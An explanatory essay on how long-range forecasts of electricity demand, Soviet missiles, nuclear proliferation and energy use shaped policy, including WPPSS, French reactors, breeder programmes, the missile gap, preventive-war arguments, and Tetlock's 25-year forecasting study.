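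Slower growth in demand affected coal and nuclear plants alike, yet between 1972 and 1983 utilities nationwide cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units. After inflation, the cost of a new reactor rose more than fivefold between plants completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, while the cost of a coal plant roughly tripled. Roughly, then, slower demand growth explains why utilities cancelled so many plants of both kinds, and construction costs explain much of why they cancelled more nuclear units than coal units.

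WPPSS defaulted because of a combination of cost overruns, demand that fell short of the forecast, and contracts that turned out to be invalid. If it had built its plants on budget, the Northwest would have had an embarrassing but probably affordable surplus of power. Cost overruns alone would have left the region paying far too much for power it needed.

The bondholders reached a settlement in 1989. Bonneville's customers had to keep paying for plants 1 and 3, which WPPSS had stopped building when they were 65 and 76 percent complete. In November 2019 Bonneville still owed about $2.3 billion in principal and interest on these two plants, and the last payment was due in 2028. Plant 2 opened in 1984 and still produces power. It cost $3.2 billion, compared with a planned $465 million.

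### Seattle's refusal

Seattle's city-owned utility, City Light, had been expected to take a 10 percent share in plants 4 and 5. An environmental group sued the city, then agreed to drop the case if the city commissioned an independent study of its future need for electricity. The study, *Energy 1990*, came out in January 1976.

The regional committee expected demand to grow by almost 5 percent a year far into the future, and assumed that people would pay for electricity whatever it cost. Unlike the committee, *Energy 1990* assumed that people would use less as the price rose, and counted conservation as an alternative to new plants.

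Price mattered a great deal in the Northwest because electricity was cheap. After an increase in 1974, Bonneville's residential rate was about a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour, so one extra cent would quadruple it. Economists often assume that consumption varies with price as $p^{-\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people respond. Even with a modest $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, quadrupling the price would cut consumption by about a third, since $4^{-0.3} \approx 0.66$. Household bills also included local costs, so they would rise by a smaller percentage and consumption would fall less. But assuming no response at all was very hard to defend.

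After contentious hearings, Seattle's city council voted against joining plants 4 and 5 in July 1976, the same month the 88 other utilities signed. The vote shows that the utilities' mistake could be seen at the time. Oregon's energy department, an environmental organisation and a project for the region's governors also produced lower forecasts around then, and the utilities' committee cut its own growth forecast from 4.9 to 3.9 percent.

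However, Seattle could afford its own study, and it commissioned one only because of a lawsuit. A small rural utility that had received Hodel's notice and had no forecasters was in a much weaker position. Seattle also saved less than it might seem, because the courts later freed the other utilities from the debt on plants 4 and 5, and Bonneville spread the cost of the first three plants across all its customers.

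Congress adopted a similar approach in the Northwest Power Act of 1980. Before Bonneville could buy power from a new nuclear plant, it had to show it had already acquired cheaper resources, particularly conservation. That year, the GAO found that most states elsewhere still approved utilities' investments with little scrutiny of the forecasts behind them.

### The French reactors

French planners also assumed that electricity use would double every ten years. A 1973 report by PEON, the official commission that advised the government on nuclear power, led to a large reactor programme under Prime Minister Pierre Messmer. *Nuclear Power*, by Global Chance, a French group critical of the industry, lists the commission's forecasts alongside the electricity the country actually used.

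| Year | Forecast in 1973 (terawatt-hours) | Actual use | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 195 | 181 | 8% |
| 1980 | 280 | 249 | 12% |
| 1985 | 400 | 303 | 32% |
| 2000 | 750 | 430 | 74% |

After 1975 the forecast implied growth of 5.5 percent a year, but the actual rate was 3.5 percent, a gap that would not have looked alarming in any single year.

Global Chance concludes that France built too many reactors. By the end of the 1970s demand was clearly falling behind the forecasts, yet the government kept ordering reactors until about 1985, and the state utility, EDF, never cancelled an order. France ended up with 58 reactors with a total capacity of 63.8 gigawatts. Most of the cost of a reactor is in building it, so leaving one idle saves little money. Global Chance also argues that the surplus left little room for energy saving and renewable power.

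The case for the programme is that the reactors were useful even without the expected growth, since they could replace plants that burned oil and coal. By the mid-1980s the reactors supplied about half of France's electricity, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985*. The full fleet, running three-quarters of the time, would produce about 420 terawatt-hours a year, almost as much as France used in 2000. Coal plants producing that much would emit close to 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The reactors avoid less than that, because France would not have relied on coal alone without them.

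The French programme was mainly a response to the demand forecast and to dependence on imported oil, rather than to concern about the climate. But people were already making a climate argument for nuclear power. In 1979 the GAO listed the absence of carbon dioxide emissions as one of three reasons to consider more nuclear power, while noting that scientists disagreed about how much carbon dioxide it would take to change the climate.

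On balance the programme seems to have been worthwhile, although the forecast was a bad reason for making it so large. The later orders are the hardest to justify given what planners knew at the time. Washington's reactors had fewer potential benefits, because the region already got most of its power from dams. WPPSS completed only one of the five, and the other four could not produce power whatever happened to demand or climate policy.

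### From reactor forecasts to plutonium

The reactor forecasts led directly to a forecast that uranium would run short, a reasonable worry for anyone who expected that many reactors. *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) reports that the world's reactors need about 180 tonnes of uranium a year for each gigawatt of capacity. The thousand gigawatts that the AEC expected in the United States alone would have used 180,000 tonnes a year, or 5.4 million tonnes over thirty years. An international survey in 2008 estimated that the world's mines could produce about the same amount, 5.5 million tonnes, from all known uranium at moderate cost.

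Breeder reactors seemed to be the answer. Ordinary reactors mainly use uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction in these reactors. But when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239, which can sustain one. A breeder runs on plutonium and has uranium-238 around its core. Plutonium releases more neutrons when fast neutrons strike it, so a breeder uses fast neutrons, and the spare ones turn uranium-238 into more plutonium than the reactor consumes. In principle this could extract a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium as ordinary reactors do.

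The first breeders would need plutonium to start up. Used fuel from ordinary reactors contains about 1 percent plutonium, and several governments set up reprocessing plants to separate it chemically. They began before anyone had built a commercially competitive breeder.

Then the reactor boom stopped. By 2010 the world had about a tenth of the nuclear capacity that planners had projected in the early 1970s, and uranium had turned out to be plentiful. Uranium was also a small part of the cost of nuclear power, adding about 0.3 cents to a kilowatt-hour at $130 a kilogram. Cochran and colleagues estimate that a breeder's extra construction cost would add 1.3 cents, even on optimistic assumptions. Even if a breeder needed no uranium and reprocessing were free, uranium would have to cost about $560 a kilogram for the breeder to break even. It cost less than $50 for most of the period from 1970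 to 2010.

Breeders were also difficult to run. They cannot use water as a coolant because it slows the neutrons, so builders chose liquid sodium, which stays at low pressure but burns in air and reacts violently with water. France's Superphénix, the largest, cost about $14 billion and operated only from 1985 to 1998. Gennadi Pshakin, who contributed to the 2010 report, disagreed with its pessimistic assessment of the future of breeders. Russia has run a large breeder since 1980.

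The total cost of fast breeder reactor programs is uncertain. *History and status of fast breeder reactor programs worldwide* (2010), in which the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of arms-control experts, announced its report, says that six countries spent over $50 billion. The report itself gives about $50 billion for Western countries and Japan. That figure is too high in one respect, because it includes research on other kinds of fission reactor. But it also counts only $1 billion for France, far less than Superphénix cost, and leaves out an estimated $12 billion spent in the Soviet Union and Russia. The true total is probably in the tens of billions either way.

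The plutonium has outlasted the plans for using it. Countries declared about 379 tonnes of civilian plutonium at the end of 2024, five tonnes more than a year earlier, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The United States owned 49.4 tonnes of this, most of which came from its weapons programme and had nothing to do with breeders. That leaves about 330 tonnes, mainly in these countries' ownership:

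- the United Kingdom, 116.8 tonnes
- France, 99.3 tonnes
- Russia, 66.1 tonnes
- Japan, 44.4 tonnes, of which all but 8.6 are in Britain and France, where Japan sent used fuel for reprocessing

NTI's *Cap and Eliminate Civil Stockpiles of Separated Plutonium* counts 371 tonnes of plutonium as enough for at least 46,000 nuclear weapons, or about 8 kilograms each. At that rate, 330 tonnes would be enough for roughly 41,000. Most civilian plutonium is outside international safeguards, although its owners have made various commitments not to use it in weapons.

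Some governments still want breeders. India has put plutonium into the fuel of its first large one, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). China has built two at Xiapu on its south-eastern coast, and IPFM reports that thermal images from October 2026 are consistent with the second running. Elsewhere, reprocessing has continued partly because it gives power companies somewhere to send used fuel while governments argue over where to bury the waste. France's own plutonium stock grew by three tonnes in 2024. Britain shut down its last breeder in 1994 and still has the largest civilian stock in the world.

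## Did forecasts about nuclear weapons lead policy astray?

Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. In mid-1961 it had four on launchers. The US government built far more missiles than the Soviet Union had at the time. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and the government worked to stop the weapons spreading. Today nine countries have them. In the late 1940s some prominent thinkers thought nuclear war with the Soviet Union was so likely that they wanted to attack it, or threaten to, before it had the bomb, but the government refused to start a war.

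The missile forecasts looked only a few years ahead, so they were not strictly long-range, but their consequences lasted much longer. The United States still keeps missiles in silos it dug in the 1960s.

### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

The "missile gap" grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many and would soon open a second factory. According to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the 1957 estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 600 heavy bombers by 1960, and the 1958 estimate was 100 to 200.

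CIA economists had found the error by reading tail numbers in photographs. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the factory was building planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The historian Tim Naftali said in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the Soviets had flown the same bombers past the attachés repeatedly. The journalist Fred Kaplan treats that account as an unconfirmed theory in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

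In November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan says Air Force Intelligence had essentially replaced "bombers" with "missiles" and kept the number. American studies had suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy their assumed targets. Because the analysts started from the assumption that the Soviets wanted to attack those targets, finding fewer bombers than expected did not make them doubt that aim.

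### The agencies disagree

By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, thought a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. He concluded that the CIA was missing tests, but the CIA slowly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

CIA estimator Howard Stoertz recalls in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the agencies largely agreed at first and began to disagree around the end of 1959. The table gives their forecasts of Soviet launchers for mid-1961, when the actual number was four.

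| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | between the services' figures | about 200 | about 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | at least 120 | "a few" |

They disagreed even more about later years. In August 1960 the Air Force expected 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the CIA director favoured an estimate of 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200. The actual number of launchers was 91.

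The Army and Navy's estimates of the Soviet missile force came closest, but not necessarily because they had analysed the evidence better. They had a motive to estimate low, since a large Soviet force would have justified a larger Air Force budget at their expense. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. For both reasons, their colleagues had some grounds to distrust their figures.

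Analysts also struggled to decide what it meant that they could not find any missile bases. Suppose there are $n$ sites scattered at random, and photographs cover a share $c$ of the places where they might be. The chance of seeing none is

$$(1-c)^n.$$

Two hundred missiles at two per site would need 100 sites. If photographs covered only a tenth of the possible area, the chance of missing every site would be about 1 in 38,000. With only four missiles at two sites, the chance of missing both would be 81 percent. Real sites are not scattered at random, and analysts can fail to recognise one, so these numbers exaggerate the strength of the evidence. But finding no sites, even with patchy coverage, was still evidence against a large force. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, replied that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries, which made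 their forecast almost impossible to disprove.

Satellite photographs largely settled the matter. The first successful mission, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. Photographs from June and July 1961 revealed two missile complexes, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The figure of four came from later analysis of the whole Soviet programme. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, only a satellite mission in late 1961 proved that unexplored Siberia was not full of missiles.

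The Soviets had decided not to deploy their first missile widely because it was huge and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. American analysts had seen them testing it and assumed they would build it in quantity. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* attributes much of the confusion to reading estimates of what the Soviets *could* build as forecasts of what they *would* build.

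### Did the estimates cause the build-up?

The estimates and Sputnik together had a large effect in the late 1950s, when the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a 1968 CIA talking paper, says the estimates "contributed" to the crisis but did not cause it, and attributes it to the shock of Soviet successes in missiles and space. The CIA had an interest in that conclusion, but Kennedy and other Democrats did campaign heavily on the gap in the 1960 election.

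The estimates explain much less about how many missiles Kennedy's government built. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that within about a month of taking office he had found a gap in America's favour. He said America had roughly 6,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's 300, most of them carried by bombers. The official estimates remained much less certain until September.

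Late that month, after the missile gap had disappeared, McNamara still recommended a very large force of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967 and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minutemen. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* estimated that the Soviets had only 25 to 50 operational launchers and would have 200 to 400 by mid-1964. Even if the Air Force's forecast of about 850 proved right, McNamara wrote, the United States would have as many.

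In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, pointed out that, by McNamara's own analysis, American forces in 1969 could destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation without any Minuteman missiles, under expected conditions (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*). The case for 1,000 Minutemen therefore depended on pessimistic assumptions, on wanting to hit military targets as well as cities, and probably on what Congress and the Air Force would accept.

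McNamara later gave forecasts more of the blame. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), he defended planning for the "worst plausible case" but conceded that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He was defending his own decisions, so his account deserves some caution. On balance, the forecasts of 1957 to 1960 explain why the build-up was so hurried, and uncertainty about the later 1960s was part of the reason, and part of the excuse, for its size.

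McNamara also had a cheaper way to protect against a bad forecast. He planned to expand Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month, so that the United States could build more if the Soviets did. New missiles would take about 26 months to deploy, and he was confident of detecting a Soviet build-up in time. With that capacity, he could probably have ordered fewer missiles at the start.

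The missile gap did other damage. Eisenhower had stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months, but pressure to find the predicted missiles helped persuade him to resume the flights. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, and a summit in Paris collapsed soon afterwards.

Later American forecasts erred in the opposite direction and were too low. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected that the Soviets would have 600 to 700 launchers in fiscal year 1968, up from a range of 514 to 582 in the 1965 estimate. A government that had learned to discount every alarming estimate would have been wrong again.

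### Fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers

In March 1963 a reporter asked Kennedy whether he still had hope for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was haunted by the feeling that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He added that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 countries with these weapons. He was giving a conditional warning to win support for the test ban.

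By 1970 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly did too. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built its first around the end of the decade. That makes eight countries at most in the 1970s. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, while Pakistan and North Korea acquired them, so nine countries have them today.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers, and its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their nuclear materials. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

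Kennedy's forecast may have been self-defeating, if the treaty and American pressure prevented the spread he feared, or mainly a false alarm, if most countries never wanted the bomb. Reaching even 15 nuclear powers in the 1970s would have taken at least seven more than there were. Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany, Italy, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had all at least studied the option, so 15 was conceivable. Reaching 25 would have taken 17 more, and it is hard to name that many countries with both the means and a serious interest. Kennedy's lower figure could therefore have been a sound warning, but the higher one looks exaggerated.

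That nearly all members of the treaty have kept to it proves little, because countries that did not want weapons had the least reason to refuse to sign. It is more useful to look at countries that were trying to get the bomb and see what made them stop:

- Sweden had largely given up its weapons plans before the treaty came into force, after long domestic opposition and arguments about cost. This supports the view that many countries would have abstained anyway.
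- South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976, after the United States warned that their whole security relationship was at risk. This is strong evidence that pressure worked.
- Taiwan joined the treaty but continued secret research. The United States made it stop in the 1970s and again in 1988, so membership alone was not enough.

Cabinet records could show whether leaders gave up weapons because of the treaty, American threats, cost or a lack of interest. America's promises to defend West Germany and Japan reduced their need for a bomb, but those promises came before Kennedy's warning, so they could not have been a response to it. Nuclear power also grew much more slowly than planners had expected, which left fewer countries with the necessary materials and skills.

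The two explanations overlap, since a country may not want nuclear weapons as long as its neighbours have none. A treaty with inspections can preserve that restraint by assuring each country that the others aren't building them. If so, asking leaders whether they wanted the bomb would understate the treaty's effect, because some would have changed their minds once a rival began building one. The forecast probably failed partly because governments acted on it, with American pressure decisive in a few important cases. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later tested how well experts could predict which countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

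### The argument for attacking first

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The case for using that advantage in a preventive war went roughly as follows:

1. The Soviet Union will soon have nuclear weapons.
2. Once both sides have them, war between them is almost certain.
3. That war will be far more destructive than one fought now.
4. The United States can win now, and winning will prevent the later war.
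5. Nothing short of war will prevent it.
6. Therefore the United States should attack now.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the government on nuclear weapons and missiles, favoured an early attack. In the best-known remark attributed to him, he asks why the bombing should wait even until later the same day. The quotation is second-hand, from a *Life* magazine article published after his death in 1957, so it is weak evidence for his exact words.

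The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He hoped it would give way but was willing to contemplate war if it refused. Arguing for an ultimatum therefore also requires assuming that the other side will probably believe the threat and submit. Russell later denied having held this view, then acknowledged it in a 1959 BBC interview, by which time he was campaigning for nuclear disarmament.

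The first premise was correct, as the Soviet test of August 1949 showed. The conclusion depends heavily on the second and fourth. Let $E$ be the harm done by a war now and $L$ the harm done by a later one. Let $p$ be the chance of the later war if the United States waits, and $q$ the chance that it happens even after an early attack, perhaps because Russia rebuilds. On expected harm alone, attacking makes sense only if

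$$E < (p-q)L.$$

Advocates of an attack were weighing a certain early war against a forecast later one. Suppose the early war would do half as much harm as the later one, and $q$ is 20 percent. The attack is then justified only if $p$ is above 70 percent. The argument succeeds if $p$ is 95 percent but fails if it is 50 percent, although a 50 percent chance of nuclear war would still be terrifying. A much smaller $p$ would be enough if the early war did little harm and was decisive, so advocates also had to be confident about how that war would go.

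Governments can change the risk of nuclear war, for example by protecting their missiles so that neither side gains by striking first, or by setting up direct communications for use in a crisis. Assuming that the risk stays the same every year can easily make a later war look inevitable. A constant 2 percent annual risk gives a 64 percent chance of war within fifty years and near certainty over centuries.

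The 77 years without nuclear war since the Soviet test are evidence against the view that war was nearly certain, but they do not show that the danger was small. If the annual risk of nuclear war had been 5 percent, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would have been only about 2 percent. At an annual risk of 2 percent, the chance would have been 21 percent, high enough that luck could easily explain the outcome.

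American governments rejected preventive war for practical and moral reasons. NSC-68, a secret policy review of 1950, judged that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. That year Truman publicly rejected preventive war after his navy secretary called for it. Eisenhower privately wondered in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but his government formally ruled out preventive war in 1954.

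The idea came up again once it was clear that the missile gap favoured the United States. The American Prospect (1994) describes a National Security Council meeting in July 1961 that discussed a surprise attack on the Soviet Union and a period of American superiority in late 1963, though discussing an attack did not mean recommending one. During the Berlin crisis that summer, the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger advised Kennedy that he was entitled to know concretely what nuclear war would mean before anyone asked him to choose it. McNamara told WGBH that he found no circumstances in which starting a nuclear war would benefit the United States. Even with a twenty-to-one American advantage, he expected that enough Soviet weapons would survive an attack to kill an unacceptable number of people in American cities.

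## How accurate are long-range forecasts, and why do they fail?

Accuracy depends heavily on the subject. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and their answers held up well 25 years later. Specialists on borders did no better than other educated people. A 1972 US government forecast of the country's energy use in 2000 was nearly twice the actual figure, while a 1980 forecast of world population for the same year was only about 5 percent too high. Many of the largest errors came from assuming that something would stay the same, and elaborate methods did little to correct them.

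### What lists of failures leave out

The forecasts of famine in India, 4 billion people in China and a thousand reactors in America are famous because they failed. Suppose that experts made 1,000 forecasts and 900 came true. Someone could still list 100 failures, just as they could if 900 had failed, so we can't infer how often forecasts fail from a list of failures alone, or from a list of successes alone.

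Such lists can also be unfair to the forecasts on them. EUISS's *What we got wrong*, a review by the European Union's security research institute, quotes *The Limits to Growth* as predicting decline before 2010. But the 1972 book said that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if current trends continued. MIRI, an institute that studies risks from AI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look into the book. His first impression was that its predictions had mostly failed, but after reading it he concluded that its main claims were conditional and that it made no significant prediction that had turned out wrong.

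But there is reason to expect influential forecasts to be worse than average. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) describes a survey in which almost 200 energy experts graded the major American energy studies of the 1970s. The studies they rated high in quality were mostly uncontroversial, and tended to get less attention and have less influence than studies with striking conclusions. If ministers mainly hear about the striking forecasts, their decisions may rest on an unrepresentative sample of what experts believe.

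### Tetlock's 25-year test

In a fair test, researchers fix the questions in advance and score the forecasts whatever the outcome. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) did this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group specialized in nuclear weapons. Nine of the 1997 group specialized in border disputes or secession.

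The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$(f - x)^2$$

Here $f$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Low scores are easy to get on rare events, because a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero is usually right. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing forecasters who answered the same questions.

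*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, added a second measure, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a country that got the bomb was higher than a randomly chosen forecast about a country that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Forecasts 25 years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters |
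|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, AUC (higher is better) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Nuclear weapons, Brier score (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, AUC | about 0.75 | about 0.75 |
| Borders, Brier score | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat a simple rule that used the average frequency of change as the forecast for every case, which scored 0.10 on nuclear weapons and 0.17 on borders. The rule relied on hindsight, since nobody knew that frequency in advance. The nuclear specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the other forecasters' fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

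The specialists were better both at spotting the countries that would become open nuclear powers and at dismissing unlikely candidates. On average, they gave Pakistan, North Korea and India a 71 to 75 percent chance of becoming open nuclear powers within 25 years, while the others gave them 51 to 54 percent. The specialists gave Taiwan a 1 percent chance, and the others gave it 7 percent. But the specialists also gave Iran 52 percent, slightly more than the others did.

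The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps when events have regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. For example, a country needs particular materials, equipment and a determined government to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them. But borders change for many local reasons, and few people are experts on both Sudan and Serbia.

Tetlock and colleagues list many weaknesses in their study. The samples were small, forecasters rated their own expertise, and most of them spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions. They had to choose probabilities in steps of 10 percent, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Also, every nuclear "yes" came from just three countries: India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested in 2006.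 The study is good evidence that some long-range forecasting is possible, but weak evidence about how much.

For rare disasters, a single quiet decade can't show which group in the study judged the danger correctly. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the others put it at 13 percent. No attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73.

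### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

Tetlock's study is unusual because few older forecasting exercises can be scored properly. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, searched for a track record of long-range forecasts and explained in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* why it was hard to find.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define reliable. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the figures needed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so when half their forecasts came true, a reader can't tell whether they were overconfident or recognized their uncertainty. There is usually no simpler forecast to compare theirs with, and they often had little reason to expect anyone to check their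 accuracy. Even when one method did better than another, few studies were designed to show why. It is also often unclear how far a record on one kind of question applies to another.

When predictions are loosely worded, their accuracy score can depend heavily on who grades them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil judged 78 percent of his own predictions for 2009 entirely correct. Luu, an outside reviewer, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. They did not grade exactly the same list, but the difference is too large to accept either number without question.

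The best-known set of old technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, and the experts judged about 45 percent of them accurate. For forecasts about computers and communications, the figure was about 80 percent. The experts rated widespread business use of computers among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst.

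Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether this means they expected that share to come true. Kahn and Wiener also listed "less likely" innovations, with rough betting odds that imply a chance of between 17 and 83 percent for each. Forecasts on the main list should then have had a chance above 83 percent, so accuracy of 45 percent looks like serious overconfidence. Muehlhauser's reading seems right, although Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular part of the future. Elsewhere in the book, they suspected that utilities would widely build breeder reactors in the 1980s and 1990s.

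### Energy forecasts

Energy forecasts are easier to score because they are numerical. Craig and colleagues compared several with actual American energy use in 2000, which was 103 exajoules. The table includes forecasts by the research institute Resources for the Future, the US government, and the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson.

| Forecast for 2000 | Exajoules | Too high by |
|---|---|---|
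| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 141 | 37% |
| US government, 1972 | 201 | 95% |
| Revised version of the 1972 forecast, 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | 63% |

The government forecast of 1972 assumed growth of 3.6 percent a year. Actual growth was about 1.2 percent, and over 28 years that difference nearly doubles the total:

$$\left(\frac{1.036}{1.012}\right)^{28} \approx 1.93.$$

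The oldest forecast in the table came closest, partly because it was made before the boom of the 1960s and assumed slower growth. It was also about right for 1980, but only by luck. Energy use grew faster than forecast in the 1960s and more slowly in the 1970s, so the errors cancelled out.

In the 1970s, the physicist Amory Lovins got the country's total energy use for 2000 almost exactly right, in a scenario meant to show that the country could prosper on less energy. But he expected renewable sources to supply 26 percent of that energy and nuclear power none, and the actual shares were about 7 and 8 percent. In the survey of energy experts, respondents seem to have graded this work on its conclusion as much as its analysis. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave it the lowest grade for quality, and those who favoured conservation gave it an A−.

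Official American projections have since been accurate for quantities but not for prices. In EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review*, which covers projections for 1994 to 2011, the average error was 33 percent for the price of imported oil but only 5 percent for oil consumption. An earlier edition, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, gives average errors as high as 53 percent for oil prices and 3 percent for consumption. These averages include projections only a few years ahead, so they understate the errors in long-range projections. Consumption is easier to predict because people keep their cars and furnaces for years, while the oil price can halve in months.

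EIA's projections still miss structural changes. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) shows that American gas production in some years exceeded even the scenario that assumed unusually generous supply. Wind and solar power also grew faster than projected, partly because the main projection assumes that current laws stay in force. It therefore assumed that tax credits would expire on schedule, but Congress kept renewing them.

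### Assumptions matter more than methods

Hudson and Jorgenson used a sophisticated economic model but did little better than the revised government forecast. In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher had already found this pattern in fifty years of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that accuracy depended mainly on core assumptions, meaning the forecaster's basic view of how the world would develop. When those were wrong, a better method rarely helped. He also found that forecasters often kept assumptions after events had made them outdated, which he called "assumption drag".

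The simplest bad assumption is that a trend will stay constant. Song Jian, for example, assumed that Chinese fertility would stay at three births per woman for a century. *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy* argues that forecasters tend to forget, or at least fail to say, that their statistical methods depend on constancy. When a trend appears as a straight line on a graph, they have no reason to look for its cause.

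People also respond to prices and scarcity, so costly electricity in the Pacific Northwest reduced the demand that its new reactors were supposed to meet. Including prices in a model may not make its forecasts accurate. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed prices for 2000 that were close to the real ones, but their forecast of consumption was 63 percent too high. Later researchers found that models of this type gave the right consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The models left out new technology that would let people use less energy at ordinary prices.

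Forecasts that share a source can look like they independently confirm each other, as when small utilities gave Bonneville its own numbers back. But averaging improved accuracy in Tetlock's data, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead, probably because individual guesses were noisiest at that range.

A single large model creates a similar false confidence. In the early 1980s IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, published a global energy study that had taken years and cost millions of dollars. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, reproduced its results almost exactly from some of its main assumptions, using a hand calculator. The computer model had added very little, so anyone who doubted those assumptions had no reason to trust the results.

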